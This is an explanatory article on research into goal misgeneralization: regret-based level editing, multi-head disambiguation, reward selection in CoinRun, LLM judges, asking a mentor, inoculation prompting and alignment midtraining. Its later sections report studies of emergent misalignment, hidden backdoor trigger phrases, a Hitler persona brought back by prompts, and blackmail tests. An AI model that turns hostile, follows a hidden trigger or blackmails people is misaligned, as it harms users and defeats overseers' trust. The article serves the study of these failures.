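When no sampled level separated the goals, replay could not find one, either alone or with the restricted edits. The researchers then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random square or swapped the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, the adversary could fill its store with separating levels and prevent goal misgeneralization even when none of the original training levels separated the goals. The designer had to let edits change the cheese's position, but didn't need to know that the mouse would otherwise seek the corner.

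### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In keys and chests, replay with edits did worse than random sampling when the adversary used the agent's highest past return to estimate the best possible return in a level. The levels that separate the goals in this game have only three chests, so an agent that concentrates on keys is unlikely to open them all quickly by luck. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is too low.

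For example, suppose the best possible return in a separating level is close to 3, but the agent has always earned 1. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is zero. Suppose also that in an ordinary level the same agent has once earned 3 and averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary then keeps the ordinary level and discards the separating one.

This affected replay with edits more than replay without them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that biased estimates can mislead an adversary more when it has more freedom to change levels. A newly edited level also has almost no record of past returns, which could add to the bias. When regret was calculated exactly, replay with edits worked in this game too, so the problem was the estimate rather than the idea of training on high-regret levels.

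Regret can be calculated exactly only in simple games, because the calculation requires knowing the best policy. Some methods instead estimate it from the agent's own predictions of its return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that these predictions depend on the current policy, which may be far from the best. The predictions could be especially misleading for an agent with the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the critic predicted reward at the end wall whether or not the coin was there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for this kind of training, since it can also favour levels where the agent does badly only because of chance.

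Another option is to train a separate agent to show how well an agent can do on a level. One method trains a single rival across all levels, and another trains a new agent for each level. The second gives better estimates, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it takes so much computation that the adversary can check fewer levels. This is a serious drawback if only one level in thousands separates the goals. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate that identifies challenging levels better than existing estimates do. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it outperformed other methods, especially in larger environments.

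*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) avoids estimating the best return by selecting levels for "learnability", which is highest when the agent succeeds in some attempts but not in others. This could miss the levels that separate the goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner would almost never reach cheese placed elsewhere, so those levels would have low learnability. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had studied how selecting for learnability affects goal misgeneralization.

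### Building the levels and trusting the reward

The method assumes that developers can train the agent in situations that separate the goals once they have found them. This is easy in a maze, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and to networks that generate environments as ways to cover a much wider range of situations. But if two goals differ only in situations that nobody can create before the agent is in use, the adversary cannot find those situations.

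The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those situations. Designers are more likely to overlook mistakes in the reward for rare cases, and the adversary calculates regret from the reward as written. For example, if a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer, a language model that gives the right answer has high regret. The adversary would select more such tests, and training would push the model to pass them.

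Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare situations where the agent fails. But a better adversary would not make the reward in those situations more reliable.

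## Steering the choice when no example separates the goals

Adversarial search for levels needs a correct reward in the levels it finds. Sometimes developers have no trustworthy label or reward for any situation that separates the goals. Information about what they want must then come from elsewhere, such as a person who picks one of several learned rules, an outside judge who watches the agent, or knowledge the network already has when training starts.

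### Several heads and a late choice

Ordinary training produces a single rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method that learns several rules at once and puts off the choice between them. It needs labelled pictures, in which the cues may always agree, and unlabelled pictures, in which they sometimes conflict. The network has several heads, which are separate final layers on top of a shared body, and each head labels every picture. Training minimises the sum

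(errors on labelled pictures) + λ₁ · (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ · (distance from the expected mix of labels)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. The last term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label. The middle term makes the heads follow different rules. For two heads, it is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures that the first head labels a and the second labels b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. The sum is zero when one head's answer doesn't help in guessing the other's. With two possible labels, mutual information is as high when one head always reverses the other's answers as when the two always agree, so training discourages both. If training rewarded disagreement instead, a head could disagree on every picture by reversing the other's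 answers, while still using the same feature.

Once the heads differ, the method ranks the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the few at the top, and the developer keeps the head that gets most of them right.

In the grid of colours and shapes, only the three training cells have labels. Suppose the unlabelled pictures come equally from all nine cells. If both heads go by colour, they always give the same label, and the mutual information is log 3, or about 1.10. If one goes by colour and the other by shape, each of the nine combinations of labels occurs once, so p(a, b) = 1/9 = p(a) · p(b) and the mutual information is zero. Both pairs fit the labelled pictures perfectly, so training favours the second pair, which has the lower mutual information. A person then chooses between its two heads by labelling one red square, with 1 for the colour head or 2 for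 the shape head.

The inductive bias still matters, because colour and shape are not the only pair of rules that scores perfectly. A pair scores perfectly if it fits the three labelled cells and gives each of the six ambiguous cells a different combination of unequal labels. There are 6! = 720 ways to do this, or 360 ignoring the order of the two rules. Another such pair is "go by colour" and a rule that gives every ambiguous picture the label that neither its colour nor its shape indicates, such as 3 for a red square. The method depends on the network's bias towards simple or available features to make colour and shape a likelier pair than the other 359.

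It also assumes that one of the heads has learned the intended rule. If the designer wants to classify red objects by colour and all others by shape, the label on the red square selects the colour head, which then gets every green triangle wrong.

### Birds without exceptions

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Waterbirds pictures in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled land bird was over land. The unlabelled set included waterbirds over land and land birds over water. The researchers trained a network with two heads and used 16 labels to choose one. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

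| Training | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with many errors | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| Two heads, then a choice | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Group DRO was unlikely to help here, since the labelled data contained no mismatched birds to give more weight to. In a more informative comparison, Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently from different random seeds, then chose between them with the same kind of labels. The better one reached only 36.0% on the worst combination, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. The two-headed network also needed fewer labels than ordinary fine-tuning. With four labels, it did better than two other methods did with 128.

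In another task, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and in training the digit always matched the vehicle. One well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head. Maps of the pixels that influenced each head also showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. A person who knew that the vehicle mattered could therefore have chosen the better head without labelling any new picture.

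The method has more trouble when there are many cues and the intended one is hard to learn. Lee and colleagues joined four small images from different collections. In training, each image predicted the label. They trained four heads and recorded the best accuracy any head achieved for each cue. This was 99.4% for the easiest cue and only 53.4% for the hardest. Guessing gives 50% on the hardest cue, and a network trained to use it reached 68.7%. The cue a designer wants the network to use could easily be the hardest one.

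The gain was also small on real chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The method raised the score for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The unlabelled pictures supply part of the missing information by showing which cues can conflict, and a person supplies the rest through labels or a judgement that selects a head. If no one can collect pictures in which the cues conflict, the middle term cannot separate the heads, because two heads that fit the data will agree on every picture.

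### One bit about the coin

For an agent, the candidates are reward functions instead of labelling rules. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the game *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, then let it explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. An algorithm called ACE compared screens from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded screens from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

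A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each candidate and choose between them, supplying the single bit of information needed. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agent for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using ACE's estimate of the chosen reward, and tested it in 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of always moving or jumping right | 55.50% |
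| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent reaches the coin by accident. Ordinary training raised this rate by less than four percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gain may come from avoiding monsters and pits. After the human choice, the agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not do in the same situation.

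The paper's full title says that it solves goal misgeneralization, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may be failures of skill. The paper doesn't compare the agent with one trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, which would have given a standard for judging this. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly the two relevant candidates. Armstrong and Gorman, two of the authors, have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE.

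The version that pursued both candidates didn't need a human to choose between them. This compromise is possible in CoinRun because an agent can often reach the coin while moving right. A classifier can't compromise this way because it can't label a red square both 1 and 2.

### A language model as the judge

A language model could take over the person's role. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues. They placed the cheese within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size. After two thirds of the 75 million training steps, they paused training and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and 300 recorded runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could not distinguish the cheese from its location. It suggested moving the cheese.

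If developers had the true reward for mazes with the cheese elsewhere, they could simply train the mouse in them. Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that they did not. They instead recorded 158 runs in such mazes, formed 1,800 pairs, and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. GPT-4 chose the second run in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model to match these preferences:

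P(first run is better) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two runs. For the rest of its training, the mouse went back to the original mazes and received this reward in place of the true one.

For seven of the ten region sizes, the mouse did better in mazes with randomly placed cheese than a mouse trained only on the true reward. The improvement was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place.

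The mouse failed at size 1 because it never trained in a maze that separates the goals, although GPT-4 had judged runs in such mazes. In the mouse's own mazes, even a perfect reward model would give full reward for going to the corner, so a more accurate model would not have helped. The agent of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, used its estimated reward in levels where the two goals conflicted.

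At the larger sizes, the true reward already separated the goals in some mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the gain there to the reward model's penalty for runs that go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. They describe only one agent of each kind per setting, so differences between seeds could explain some of the gain.

The information about the intended goal came from the researchers' written description of the task and from what GPT-4 had learned about such descriptions in training. GPT-4 could not solve the mazes itself, but it could usually tell when a mouse was pursuing the wrong goal. If the intended goal were less familiar, GPT-4 might mistake another goal for it, as the agent does.

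### Asking for help at the wrong time

An agent could also ask for advice while it is in use. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent, which had trained with randomly placed coins and stood in for a human expert, chose the next move.

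At first, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain. One such rule made it ask when its most likely action had a lower probability than in most training situations. In 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent always did better with these rules than without help, even when it asked rarely. But it seldom asked when it came across the coin, and mostly asked at the end wall, after it had missed the coin and the level had not ended as usual.

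An agent with the wrong goal may have no doubt about what to do. For example, an agent that has learned to go right faces no difficult choice when the coin is in the middle of the level. Uncertainty about actions is therefore a better sign of a lost skill than of a wrong goal.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. On raw screens, it did barely better than the rules based on uncertainty, perhaps because a coin covers few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal activations, but only about as well as asking the expert at random moments. Asking at random had clearly beaten the uncertainty rules, probably because it brought in the expert before the agent passed the coin.

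To find out how much room for improvement there was, the researchers trained two helpers to decide when to call the expert. They trained both directly on the test levels, which developers could not normally do, and both did far better than every other method. The helper given the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, usually near ledges, where many of the coins were.

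Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. That is plausible because the agent never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. By contrast, the maze network that tracked the cheese had trained with it in 25 different squares. But the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked so well that the helper had little to gain from detecting the coin in the activations, even if some trace of it was there.

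In this experiment, the expert supplied the information about the goal because it had trained on the true reward in levels that separate the goals. In practice, the expert would be a human supervisor with limited time. The agent would still have to recognise when it needs help, and it may lack the concept it needs to do so.

### An instruction that accounts for the unwanted trait

Instructions in the training prompts can also steer what a language model learns, because the model can already follow instructions before fine-tuning starts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed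 the instruction for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

Even with the instruction, the training data are ambiguous, because "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" fit the new examples equally well. But the model follows the second rule before training, so it has almost nothing to learn about Spanish. In language-model training, the gradient that raises the next word's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.05. This resembles gradient starvation, except that developers reduce the error on purpose.

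Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. In the later training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts which bring out an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training are better at keeping the model from learning it. This is expected if the prompt works by making the behaviour unsurprising.

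The more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with undisclosed security flaws, can start to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples, then removed it for the test. This made misaligned answers much rarer for three data sets. The models still wrote insecure code, so the instruction limited how far the training spread without undoing what it taught directly.

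A person supplies the missing information by describing the trait the model should not adopt. The description must be about the right trait, since a very similar prompt that did not mention errors in the code had no effect, but it can be fairly general. In one experiment, half of the training examples paired a hidden trigger phrase with insecure code. The researchers told the model that it was evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt", without giving the phrase, and the trigger lost most of its effect. Writing even a general description requires some idea of what the data might teach.

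### The trait behind the prompt

If an inoculated model learns to show a trait when told to, the trait should return when the instruction does. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that it does, and that a much weaker cue can also bring it back. They used a data set in which 90 answers about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models trained on it gave their name as Hitler in 31% of test answers. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers when tested without it.

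When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate at which models claimed to be Hitler rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate for models without inoculation. It was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between seeds. With the prompt about being funny, some models never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time. A different training instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that instruction brought it back.

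The conflict test is harder to apply because a model can behave as intended on every standard question and still express the unwanted trait when a prompt shares a few words with an instruction from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the trait when the model's activations for them are closer to those for the training instruction, which offers some help in choosing test prompts.

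Dubiński and colleagues also looked into why Anthropic had better results. Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a reinforcement learning setting similar to the one the company uses for its products, and that the company had begun using the technique to train Claude. In reinforcement learning, unlike in the other experiments, the model learns from its own answers, which usually include written reasoning.

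Both differences seem to help. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions under the original instruction after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, it also stopped giving misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 6.3% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning behind them. But Qwen3-32B did not reliably benefit from training on its own answers, and none of these experiments used actual reinforcement learning.

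### Documents about how AI systems behave

Developers could also try to shape a model's expectations before training it on ambiguous data. More pre-training made language models more likely to learn rules based on grammar, so training on text about AI systems might make them more likely to learn the motives developers intend. OpenAI's March 2026 report *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to do this in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

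The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems faced a temptation and behaved well. The second was trained on a similar set in which the AI systems behaved badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on maths and code but no safety training.

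On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in an earlier study of the same documents, where models trained on the good examples chose the better action about 75% of the time and those trained on the bad examples about 60%. The two sets of documents led to similar behaviour on all but two of the more realistic conversation tests. The version trained on the good examples did better on a test of whether it would commit blackmail, while the version trained on the bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tasks where the models acted as agents, the three versions averaged about the same score.

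With either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in conversation as the version without them. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may matter more than whether the fictional systems in them behave well. Behaviour on most of the conversation tests also improved during later reinforcement learning, which had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

An earlier preference doesn't always fade, as Brown and Young found with their maze agents. OpenAI's reasoning training covered far more varied tasks than theirs, and may have changed the model's general habits along with its skills. The documents may also never have had much influence on the model's behavior in situations unlike those they described. The experiment used only one kind of document and one training run per version, and the researchers note that 340 million tokens may be too few.

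The documents convey the intended goal through examples of what a good AI system does, but they don't explain how the model should interpret the data it will be trained on next. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach that directly in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a marker with no previous meaning and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly where the marker appears but are otherwise well behaved. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in every prompt, and tested it without the marker.

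The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts without the documents. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour in six other tests was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. It still picked up harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. So documents can affect what a model learns later, at least when they explain the later data and little training comes in between. But the result did not hold reliably in versions of the model with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data also brought back some of the bad behaviour without the marker. Inoculation prompting without the documents reduced risky advice more than the documents did.
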